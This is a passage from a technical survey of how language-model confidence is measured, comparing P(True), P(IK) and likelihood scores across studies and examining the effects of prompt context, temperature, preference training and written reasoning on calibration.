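The extra confidence made the scores less accurate as probabilities. A person might reasonably treat their own earlier answer as evidence, because they may have had a good reason for giving it, but on these questions the model's turn contained a wrong option three times out of four. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had given it when measuring confidence.

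Gekhman and colleagues put the proposed answers in the user's turn, so this bias cannot explain their results. The bias could also leave rankings unchanged if it raised the log-odds of every answer equally. Comparisons across models or prompts are less reliable, because models differ and scores cannot exceed 1.

Models can also be lenient when they grade in words. In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), a study of Indian riddles in several languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39.09% of the riddles. When asked whether its own answers were right, it accepted all the correct ones but rejected only 4.34% of the wrong ones. At those rates, an answer it accepts has a 40.2% chance of being right, compared with 39.1% for its answers overall.

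However, a yes/no verdict discards information. If a model gave its correct answers a P(True) of 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.80, it would say "yes" to all of them, but the scores would separate them perfectly. The riddle result therefore shows serious overconfidence, but not how well P(True) ranks the answers.

A model can also be lenient towards text from related models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested models in several languages as judges of model responses. For most pairings and criteria, the judges favoured responses from their own model or a related one. They were choosing between two responses, but a preference for familiar text could also affect P(True) when the candidates come from different models.

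### When P(True) ranks answers worse than likelihood

P(True) did not keep its lead on two much larger models. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compares P(True) on three sets of factual questions with perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as length-normalized likelihood. A refusal to answer counts as zero confidence. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

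| Model | Questions | P(True) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | SimpleQA | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | NQ-Open | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | PopQA | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 235B | SimpleQA | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 235B | NQ-Open | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 235B | PopQA | 0.54 | 0.78 |

For GPT-OSS-120B, P(True) performed close to chance on two of the three sets. Perplexity performed better than P(True) in all six cases, although P(True) had lower calibration error for Qwen3 on every set.

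These results do not directly contradict the finding that P(True) beats both likelihood scores. Gekhman and colleagues ranked many candidate answers to the same question, while Tao and colleagues ranked one answer per question across different questions. Likelihood may be good at detecting hard questions, because a model that doesn't know the answer tends to spread its probability over many answers, but this would not help rank answers to the same question. The models and prompts also differed, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much each difference matters.

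Results for code are mixed even within a single task. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) had models pick the one correct program out of four. They compared length-normalized likelihood with P(True), which they measured as the probability of "True" without dividing by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The table gives the percentage of problems on which each score picked the correct program. Guessing would score about 25%.

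| Model | BigCodeBench, likelihood | BigCodeBench, P(True) | HumanEval, likelihood | HumanEval, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 5.0 | 41.1 | 36.8 | 6.7 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.8 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 26.5 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 6.4 | 27.3 | 36.5 | 9.9 |

P(True) was far ahead on BigCodeBench, but only Qwen did much better than guessing. Likelihood probably did so badly there because the correct program was the benchmark's reference solution, while the three wrong ones came from large language models, and a language model is likely to assign higher probability to code in that style. On HumanEval, P(True) lost to likelihood for three of the four models. Qwen picked the correct program only 6.7% of the time, so far below chance that the score must have systematically favoured wrong programs. The score was not divided by the total probability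 of "True" and "False", which may have contributed, since that total can vary from program to program.

Hidden states did better, as in the study of factual questions. Ribeiro and colleagues used a small part of each benchmark to find a direction in the hidden states that separates correct from incorrect programs. When they scored programs along this direction, they picked the correct one in 50–56% of BigCodeBench tasks and 41–61% of HumanEval tasks.

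Phalod tested P(True) on the same multiple-choice questions as the summed and averaged likelihoods. The model first chose the option with the highest averaged log-likelihood, then judged whether that option was correct. Phalod tried two wordings of the judgement prompt, a plain question and one that framed the task as an audit. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of whichever likelihood score did better.

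| Questions | Model | P(True), plain | P(True), audit | Better likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-1.5B | 0.765 | 0.770 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 0.886 | 0.879 | 0.753 |
| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.463 | 0.489 | 0.533 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.608 | 0.624 | 0.659 |
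| TruthfulQA | Qwen-1.5B | 0.548 | 0.620 | 0.634 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 0.667 | 0.665 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.363 | 0.372 | 0.562 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.494 | 0.524 | 0.614 |

P(True) beat both likelihood scores in three of the ten cases, all on school science questions. It never did so on TruthfulQA, perhaps because a model that has learned a misconception may both write it and judge it true, in which case the judgement adds no information. Phalod suggests a similar explanation but notes that the two question sets differ in other ways.

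Qwen-7B did better than the smaller Qwen-1.5B on both sets, but DeepSeek's model, which is about as large as Qwen-7B, did no better than guessing on either. Changing the wording of the prompt made little difference on the science questions, but on TruthfulQA it raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.363, which means that its wrong answers usually had a higher P(True) than its correct ones.

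A higher AUROC did not always mean fewer errors. On the science questions, Phi-2 had a higher AUROC with P(True) than with the summed score, but among the half of its answers with the highest confidence, 26.8% were wrong with P(True) and 25.3% with the summed score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to P(True) because it was computed for answers chosen by the averaged rule, while the summed score was used both to choose answers and to rate them. A fairer test would compute P(True) for every option and choose the highest. In some cases P(True) also ranked answers better than the averaged score but had a worse ECE or Brier score, so it could help a program decide which answers to withhold even where its value is not a reliable probability that an answer is right.

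## P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer

P(True) needs a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues also wanted a score for the question alone, so they defined P(IK) as the probability that the model will answer correctly when sampled at temperature 1. The value it should match is the total probability of all correct answers:

target(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every correct answer y to the question x

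They estimate this target by sampling 30 answers to each question and counting how many are correct. If 20 are, the target is 0.67.

P(IK) also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example in which the model has to name a composite integer (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. Of these numbers, 74 are composite, so a model that picked at random would have a P(IK) target of 0.74 without knowing what "composite" means.

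### An added output trained on the model's own record

Kadavath and colleagues considered training the model to state its confidence as a percentage. They hoped this version would do well on new tasks when the prompt included examples, but early experiments showed no major gains. They instead gave the model an extra output, called a value head, which computes one logit at the last token of the question. The logistic function turns this logit, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

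P(IK) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If 20 of the 30 answers sampled for a question are correct, the training data contain 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The score that fits these labels best is 20/30. Training adjusts the whole model along with the new output.

P(IK) is therefore a logit readout only in a broad sense, because its logit doesn't correspond to any token in the vocabulary. Training also gives it information about the model's successes and failures that the original model may have lacked, so a trained P(IK) can predict success well without measuring what the model believed before training.

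### What a coherent model would score

P(IK) should differ from P(True) even in a perfectly coherent model. Suppose a question has one correct answer, and a model has credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in three candidates. Suppose also that it gives each answer as often as it believes it, which real models may not do. It then gives the first answer and is right with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, and likewise for the others. Its expected success is

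0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

P(IK) should be 0.46 because it is a credence that a sampled answer will be right, while P(True) for the best answer should be 0.6 because it is a credence that this particular answer is right.

The model's expected success also depends on how it answers. It would be 0.6 if the model always gave its most probable answer, and 0.88 if it could sample five answers and needed only one to be right. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, treat these as separate targets when they train predictors of a model's success.

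For credences q₁ to qₙ that add up to 1, with m as the largest, the sum of squares has these limits:

m² ≤ q₁² + … + qₙ² ≤ m

The lower limit holds because m² is one of the terms, and the upper limit holds because no qᵢ² is larger than m × qᵢ. If the best answer has a credence of 0.6, expected success is 0.52 when a single other answer has the remaining 0.4, and it falls towards 0.36 as that 0.4 is split among more answers. A P(IK) within these limits does not indicate incoherence, even if it is far below the P(True) of the best answer.

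The two scores can also rank questions differently even when neither is wrong. Suppose one question has a best answer with a credence of 0.6 and forty other answers with 0.01 each, while another question has two candidate answers with 0.55 and 0.45. P(True) for the best answer is higher for the first question, but expected success is higher for the second, at 0.505 compared with 0.364.

A more general rule drops the assumption that the model samples answers as often as it believes them. If fᵢ is how often the model gives answer i, and cᵢ is its credence that this answer is correct, then

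expected success = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

If P(True) measures the model's credences, P(IK) should equal the average P(True) of the model's own sampled answers. This also holds for questions with several correct answers. In the headache example, the model named acetaminophen, ibuprofen and wrong drugs with frequencies of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If its credences in them were 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, its P(IK) should be 0.86. A P(IK) higher than the P(True) of every answer the model might give would be a real inconsistency, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

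The Volvo question shows that coherence and accuracy can conflict. Gemma answered "BMW" with a probability of 0.761 and gave that answer a P(True) of 0.941. BMW alone therefore contributes 0.72 to the rule's average, so a P(IK) below 0.72 would be inconsistent with Gemma's other scores. But the training target is at most 0.24, the upper limit given earlier for the total probability of all wordings of "Volvo". Training P(IK) towards that target would make it more accurate but less consistent with P(True).

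Finally, confidence measures taken before and after answering can disagree without either being faulty, because answering can provide new information, for example when the model works through a calculation. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the confidence models stated in words was usually better calibrated and more predictive of correctness after they had answered than before. The gains were generally modest, and smaller for factual recall than for questions that need longer reasoning.

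### Transfer from trivia to other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia questions, then tested it on arithmetic, Python functions, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and LAMBADA, a set of story passages that are each missing a word. For comparison, they trained another version on all of these tasks except GSM8K. The table gives the results for the 52-billion-parameter model. AUROC here measures how well the score separates questions with a target above 0.5 from the rest.

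| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions and ranked arithmetic questions very well. It was poorly calibrated on the other tasks, where its scores were mostly too low. On LAMBADA, the scores were so uniformly low that the Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would give.

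Neither version was trained on GSM8K. The version trained on four tasks ranked GSM8K questions better than the version trained on one, but its scores were too high instead of mostly too low. Transfer generally improved with model size.

### Source texts and hints

P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant information, although its training used questions without such information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. The score rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Relevant articles also raised the average score on trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

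For GSM8K problems, the researchers added part or all of a worked solution as a hint. P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of the solution. Solutions that led to a wrong answer produced lower scores than correct ones, though they still partly misled the model. Solutions to a different problem lowered P(IK).

P(IK) thus depends on more than whether the topic is familiar. But a relevant article would make the rodeo question easier for almost any reader, so these results don't show whether P(IK) measures what this particular model knows or how hard the question is in general.

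### The model's own knowledge or the question's difficulty

To separate these possibilities, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training texts. They trained each model's P(IK) on its own successes, then looked at the trivia questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for model A and 826 for model B.

| Group of questions | Average score from model A | Average score from model B |
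|---|---|---|
| Only A correct | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B correct | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to its own group of questions, though the differences were small (0.055 for A and 0.068 for B). If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have scored the same group higher, so P(IK) also contains some information specific to each model.

That information could still come from the training labels, which record the kinds of question each model gets right. Another model could learn the same thing from those labels, so Kadavath and colleagues also trained each model to predict the other's successes. B reached an AUROC of 0.872 in predicting its own successes, compared with 0.846 for A. Both models reached 0.863 in predicting A's successes, so only the first comparison favours self-knowledge.

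Later work with larger models found no advantage in having a model predict its own correctness. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer an exam question correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This is a weak test, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern with other models and without training, and concluded that a record of past successes matters more than access to the model.

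Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, explain why such comparisons can miss self-knowledge. They trained probes to predict a model's success from hidden states computed before answering, either the model's own or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own states gave no consistent advantage. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a signal about one model's success also predicted the other's.

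On questions where the two models differed, a model's own states did better for factual recall but not for mathematics. Even when the rivals included a 32-billion-parameter model, the three smaller models' own states beat the best rival's by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, on three factual question sets. The advantage appeared only after the early layers, which fits the idea that it comes from a model's attempt to retrieve a fact. The advantage is small, and the reported gains imply that even the probes on a model's own states had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these hard questions.

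*No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on the hidden states of six models with predictors that used only a separate model's embedding of the question. Both were trained on trivia questions. The embedding predictor did better on new trivia questions for five of the six models. When the questions asked which country a city is in, the probe did better for all six, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88 against 0.66 to 0.71. Neither worked well on GSM8K. The hidden states therefore contain a signal that carries over to new factual topics, but the study did not test whether another language model's hidden states would have predicted success equally well.

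Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition mathematics problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. Probes predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's own success rate with a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. Noise may explain part of this gap, because the researchers estimated the success rates of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, from only five samples per problem. Even for that model, the predicted success rate was a better guide to failure than human difficulty. So the probe does not measure only what people find hard, though it could still measure what language models in general find hard.

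### Accuracy on familiar questions, concentration on others

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked what a model learns when trained to predict its own success. They trained ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine or arithmetic. They measured a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it assigned to the correct option. Before training, the confidence that models stated in words had an average correlation of 0.04 with this accuracy. The trained score had a correlation of 0.73 on topics left out of the training set.

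They then compared the score with how concentrated the model's answer distribution was, whichever option it favoured. The score correlated more strongly with accuracy on arithmetic questions similar to the training set, but more strongly with concentration on less similar questions, including when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine. For Qwen3.5 9B on unfamiliar medical topics, the score's correlation was 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy.

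The sum-of-squares calculation helps explain this. A coherent model's expected success depends only on how its credences are spread, so it measures their concentration. With four options, it cannot fall below 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Qwen's scores on the four-option medical questions also never fell below 0.25, although its accuracy was often lower because it consistently chose the same wrong option. Yax and colleagues measured concentration by entropy, so they did not test the sum of squares directly.

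They call using concentration first-person metacognition, because it depends on the model's own state. They call using a learned record third-person metacognition, because an outside observer could learn the same record. The record helps only on questions like those in the training set. On other questions, a model that is sure of a wrong answer gets a high score, since its answers are just as concentrated as when it is sure of a right one.

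## How prompt, training and reasoning change the same score

The same confidence measure can give very different scores to the same answer from the same model, because token probabilities depend on the text before the answer. They also depend on the temperature and the model's post-training.

### One answer in three contexts

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) isolated the effect of the scoring context. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, which gives 20 settings with roughly 700 to 1,200 questions each. The questions had no listed options. The prompt asked the model to write a short guess after the label "Guess:" and to give the probability that the guess was correct.

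Kim and Kang then kept every answer and its correctness label fixed and computed the answer's length-normalized likelihood in three contexts. The table gives averages over the 20 settings.

| Text before the answer | Mean score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question: the user's turn holds the question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| The user's turn holds the question, and the model's turn opens with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
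| Original prompt: the user's turn holds the full instructions, and the model's turn opens with "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The same answers scored almost five times as high after the original prompt as after the bare question. The average ECE hardly differed, but only because the errors went in opposite directions. The mean score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt.

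The context also changed how the scores ranked the answers. AUROC was higher after the original prompt in every setting, and a change of scale alone cannot raise AUROC. Kim and Kang confirmed this by fitting an increasing function that converts scores into probabilities of being correct. Even with a separate function for each context, the Brier score was 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 after the original prompt. Applying one context's function to the other's scores made the Brier score 0.12 to 0.15 worse than using the matching function. A threshold chosen under one prompt may therefore fail under another.

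The prompt also changes which method scores higher. The probabilities the models stated in words had an average AUROC of 0.702, which is higher than that of the token score after the bare question but lower than that of the token score after the original prompt.

### Which part of the prompt matters

The original prompt differs from the bare question in several ways, so Kim and Kang combined four sets of instructions with two labels at the start of the model's turn.

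| Instructions | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" | Mean score, "Answer:" | Mean score, "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Request for a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Original prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Original prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

Asking for a short guess made the largest difference. Moving "Answer:" from the user's turn to the model's turn lowered AUROC only from 0.568 to 0.549. With the "Guess:" label, asking for a probability raised the mean score from 0.663 to 0.732 but barely changed AUROC. The effect of each edit depends on the others, so the table can't be used to attribute a fixed share of the change to any one part of the prompt.

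The chain rule may explain why the request for a short guess matters, although Kim and Kang did not test this explanation. The probability that a reply opens with a particular bare name is the probability that the model uses this format, multiplied by the probability of that name given the format. Suppose two questions have one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 given the format. If the instructions make the format 95% likely for both, the scores are 0.86 and 0.48. Without those instructions, a chat model might usually answer in full sentences, and use the short format 2% of the time for the first question and 10% for the second. The scores are then 0.018 and 0.050, so the second question now scores higher.

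Results from a multiple-choice version fit this explanation. Both prompts in that version told the model to answer with a letter, though one also asked for a probability. Changing the context moved AUROC by only 0.043 on average. Qwen3.5 9B was an exception, with changes of 0.173 and 0.122 on the two question sets.

Another possible explanation is that an answer scores well in the context that produced it, since greedy decoding picks likely tokens. To check this, Kim and Kang generated a second set of answers by asking for a short guess. After the bare question, the two sets had almost the same mean score (0.149 and 0.157). After the original prompt, the first set, which that prompt had produced, scored 0.732 and the second set 0.545. But the second set also had a higher AUROC after the original prompt (0.730) than after the bare question (0.573), although neither context had produced it.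 An answer's origin therefore affects its score but does not explain the whole improvement in ranking.

The method of combining token probabilities affected AUROC less than the context did. Using only the first token's probability instead of the length-normalized likelihood changed AUROC by an average of 0.070 after the bare question and 0.026 after the original prompt, compared with 0.189 for changing the context.

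The effect of context was at least as large in four bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, where AUROC changed by an average of 0.137 and rose in only 9 of 20 settings. This may be because a short answer is already a natural continuation of "Answer:" for a base model. However, base models often ignored the requested format, and Kim and Kang could use fewer than 20% of the answers from two of them.

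### Paraphrased instructions

Instructions with the same meaning can produce different scores. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) wrote ten versions of a request for a short answer, such as "Answer the question with minimal words". They tested nine models on four sets of factual questions and calculated the standard deviation of each answer's score across the ten versions. This standard deviation averaged 0.084 for length-normalized likelihood and 0.061 for P(True).

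These averages are much smaller than the shift that Kim and Kang found, probably because all ten versions ask for the same format. But P(True) for a single answer can change a lot, even though Xia and colleagues changed only the instruction for writing the answer, not the question about whether it was true. GPT-4o correctly named the frog in the children's series *Hector's House* as Kiki. Its P(True) for this answer was at least 0.99 with eight versions of the request, and 0.68 and 0.38 with the other two. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model assigned a P(True) between 0.01 and 0.50 to a wrong answer about a dance contest, depending on the version.

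A model's credence in "the frog was called Kiki" should not depend on the wording of a request for brevity. Averaging over several wordings would reduce the variation, but the average would still depend on which wordings the researcher chose.

### Temperature

Temperature, T, is a number by which a program divides every logit before applying softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Dividing the logits by a temperature T is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. Temperature does not change how the tokens rank at a given step.

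However, the order of longer answers can change. Suppose answers A and B each have two tokens. A's first token has probability 0.45, and its second is then certain. B's first token has probability 0.55, and its second then has probability 0.6, with the remaining 0.4 on a single alternative.

| Temperature | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.289 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.330 |
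| 0.5 | 0.401 | 0.415 |
| 0.25 | 0.309 | 0.577 |

As the temperature approaches 0, A's probability falls to 0 and B's rises to 1. The reversal happens because softmax rescales the probabilities at every step. If a program instead raised the probability of each whole answer to the power 1/T and rescaled once, A would remain more probable. Greedy decoding is the temperature 0 limit, so it would write B even though A is more probable at temperature 1.

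Temperature can also reorder scores across questions, even when each answer is a single letter. Suppose the options for one question have probabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0, and those for another have 0.58, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14. At temperature 1, the first question's top answer scores higher. At temperature 0.5, the top scores become 0.69 and 0.85, and the order reverses. This cannot happen to P(True) if one divides it by the combined probability of "true" and "false", because temperature then only scales the gap between two logits, by the same factor for every question.

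Sampling at a temperature other than 1 also changes answer-class probabilities. In the example above, about 45% of samples would give answer A at temperature 1, and about 31% at temperature 0.25.

### Calibration before and after human-feedback training

Human-feedback training adjusts a model to produce replies that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that a model trained this way was poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the problem. With two options, this would lower a score of 0.98 to 0.83. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) similarly described a base model that was well calibrated but became clearly less so after further training.

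Rewarding a model for correct answers can make it overconfident. Suppose that, on a group of questions, one answer is right 70% of the time and another 30%. A model that gives the two answers in these proportions is calibrated, and is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). If it always gives the likelier answer, it is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of that answer towards 1, even though the answer is right only 70% of the time. Next-token training does not have this effect, because its loss is a proper scoring rule.

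Comparing base models with released chat models cannot isolate this effect, because chat models have usually gone through several kinds of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one further trained to imitate example replies using the same loss as base training, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two.

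The researchers measured calibration with answer-class probabilities, so a preference for full sentences cannot explain the difference. Their comparison of many models also indicates that good calibration does not require much knowledge. Among base models that answered directly, calibration error did not depend on accuracy, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

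A temperature correction works best when training has made all scores too extreme in a similar way. If training raises the scores of some wrong answers above those of right ones, rescaling the logits of a single token cannot correct the ranking.

### Scores after written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this text becomes part of the scoring context. If r is a chain of reasoning, the probability of an answer a to a question x is an average over all the chains the model might write:

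P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r), summed over every chain r

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains conclude that the answer is 42 and 40% conclude that it is 36, and the model writes each chain's conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of 42 is about 0.60, but a researcher who reads the token probabilities after a single chain sees 0.99 for whichever answer that chain reached.

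*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) measured option-letter probabilities for seven models on MMLU, once when they answered directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions on which a model chose the same option both times, so each model's accuracy is the same in both columns.

| Model | ECE, direct | ECE, after reasoning | Same option: ECE, direct | Same option: ECE, after reasoning |
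|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter for all seven models, more so for wrong answers than for right ones. Over all questions, calibration improved for the two GPT-4o models, whose accuracy also rose. On questions where reasoning didn't change the chosen option, calibration got worse for every model.

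Reasoning can justify higher confidence, as when a calculation gives a model good grounds for its answer. But the score can also rise when the reasoning doesn't support the answer. One model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. It wrote that all four were symptoms, then chose the right option anyway. The probability it gave that option was about ten percentage points higher than without the reasoning.

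Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied models that process both images and text. The table shows how well each score ranked the answers of Qwen3-VL 8B on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images. On this scale, 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. The last column is for a version of the model trained to reason.

| Score | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Trained to reason |
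|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.406 | 0.178 | −0.050 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Share of ten samples that give the most common answer | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Accuracy rose from 63.6% without reasoning to 80.3% for the version trained to reason, while sequence probability became almost useless for ranking. The share of matching samples became more useful, as expected from the formula, because it uses many chains. The probability of "yes", a version of P(True), gave mixed results, but unlike the two likelihood scores, it did not rise systematically after reasoning.

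Welch and colleagues tested whether the scores rose because the reasoning already contained the answer. In 3,900 responses to general-knowledge questions about images, they replaced every mention of the answer in the reasoning with a mask symbol, then scored the same answers again. The ranking value of sequence probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that the mentions caused much of the drop in ranking value on these questions. The result was less clear on MathVista, where masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it removed steps the solutions needed.

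The confidence score also jumps during reasoning instead of changing gradually. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), the probability of GPT-OSS-20B's final answer to competition mathematics problems was mostly close to either its level without reasoning or its level after all the reasoning. A single sentence usually caused the jump, which came 43–68% of the way through the reasoning for this model but often only 13–23% of the way through for one of Google's Gemma 4 models.

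*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) also found that, across five models and five benchmarks, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after a model's provisional answer first matched its final one. A model could still switch to another answer and return later, so a first match does not prove that it had settled.

Averaging over reasoning chains removes dependence on a single chain but does not guarantee calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned first. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 1. Instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on school problems but overconfident on harder ones.

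Their theory predicts that reasoning can break calibration. For training to correct a model's confidence in an answer, the model must be able to estimate, before it starts writing, how often it will reach that answer. This is easy for "What is the capital of France?" but hard for a problem that takes many steps. They tested this by training small additions to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each answer. Where these predictions were more accurate, the model was also better calibrated.

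### Access to token probabilities

Anyone can compute all these scores for a model with downloadable weights. For a commercial model, the provider decides which probabilities its interface returns. In July 2025, Google added token probabilities to the Gemini interface on Vertex AI, its cloud service. The interface returned the probability of each chosen token and of its most likely alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*).

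Newer Gemini models appear to no longer return token probabilities. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message stating that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature. According to the thread, the feature had worked until that day, and an update says it had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 too. These are users' reports, and Google may have changed its support since.

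Partial access allows only some comparisons. If an interface returns the most probable alternatives for each token the model writes, a researcher can compute the sequence probability of the model's own answer. They can also compute option-letter probabilities and P(True) if the relevant tokens are among those alternatives. They cannot score an answer the model did not write, such as "Volvo Buses" in the earlier example. Xia and colleagues therefore could not score a fixed answer from GPT-4o under all ten versions of the request, so they scored whatever the model wrote each time. Some of the variation in GPT-4o's likelihood scores may come from changes in the answer.

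If the interface returns only text, a researcher can still estimate an answer's answer-class probability by sampling many replies and counting how often that answer appears. They can estimate P(True) by asking many times whether an answer is true and counting the "true" replies. With 100 replies and an underlying probability of 0.9, the standard error is 0.03, so this sample is too small to reliably distinguish 0.90 from 0.93.

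## Arguments for and against reading token probabilities as credences

Treating a score as a credence requires a rule for converting token probabilities into a number for a proposition, and a reason to think that this number measures strength of belief. Thomas Hofweber and three colleagues offer both in *Are language models rational?*

### A definition built on "yes" and "no"

Hofweber and colleagues start from the question "Is it the case that p?" and look at how likely the model is to agree. They call this link between words and propositions the Minimal Assent Connection. Let as(p) be the total probability of every reply that affirms p, such as "yes", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more", and let ds(p) be the total for every reply that denies it. The model's credence in p is then

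cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)]

Suppose a model is asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*. It assigns a probability of 0.60 to "yes", 0.12 to other affirmations, 0.18 to "no", and 0.10 to replies that neither affirm nor deny. Its credence is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. Counting only "yes" and "no", as the paper suggests for a practical approximation, gives 0.77. The definition is in effect P(True) for statements, summed over all wordings of the reply.

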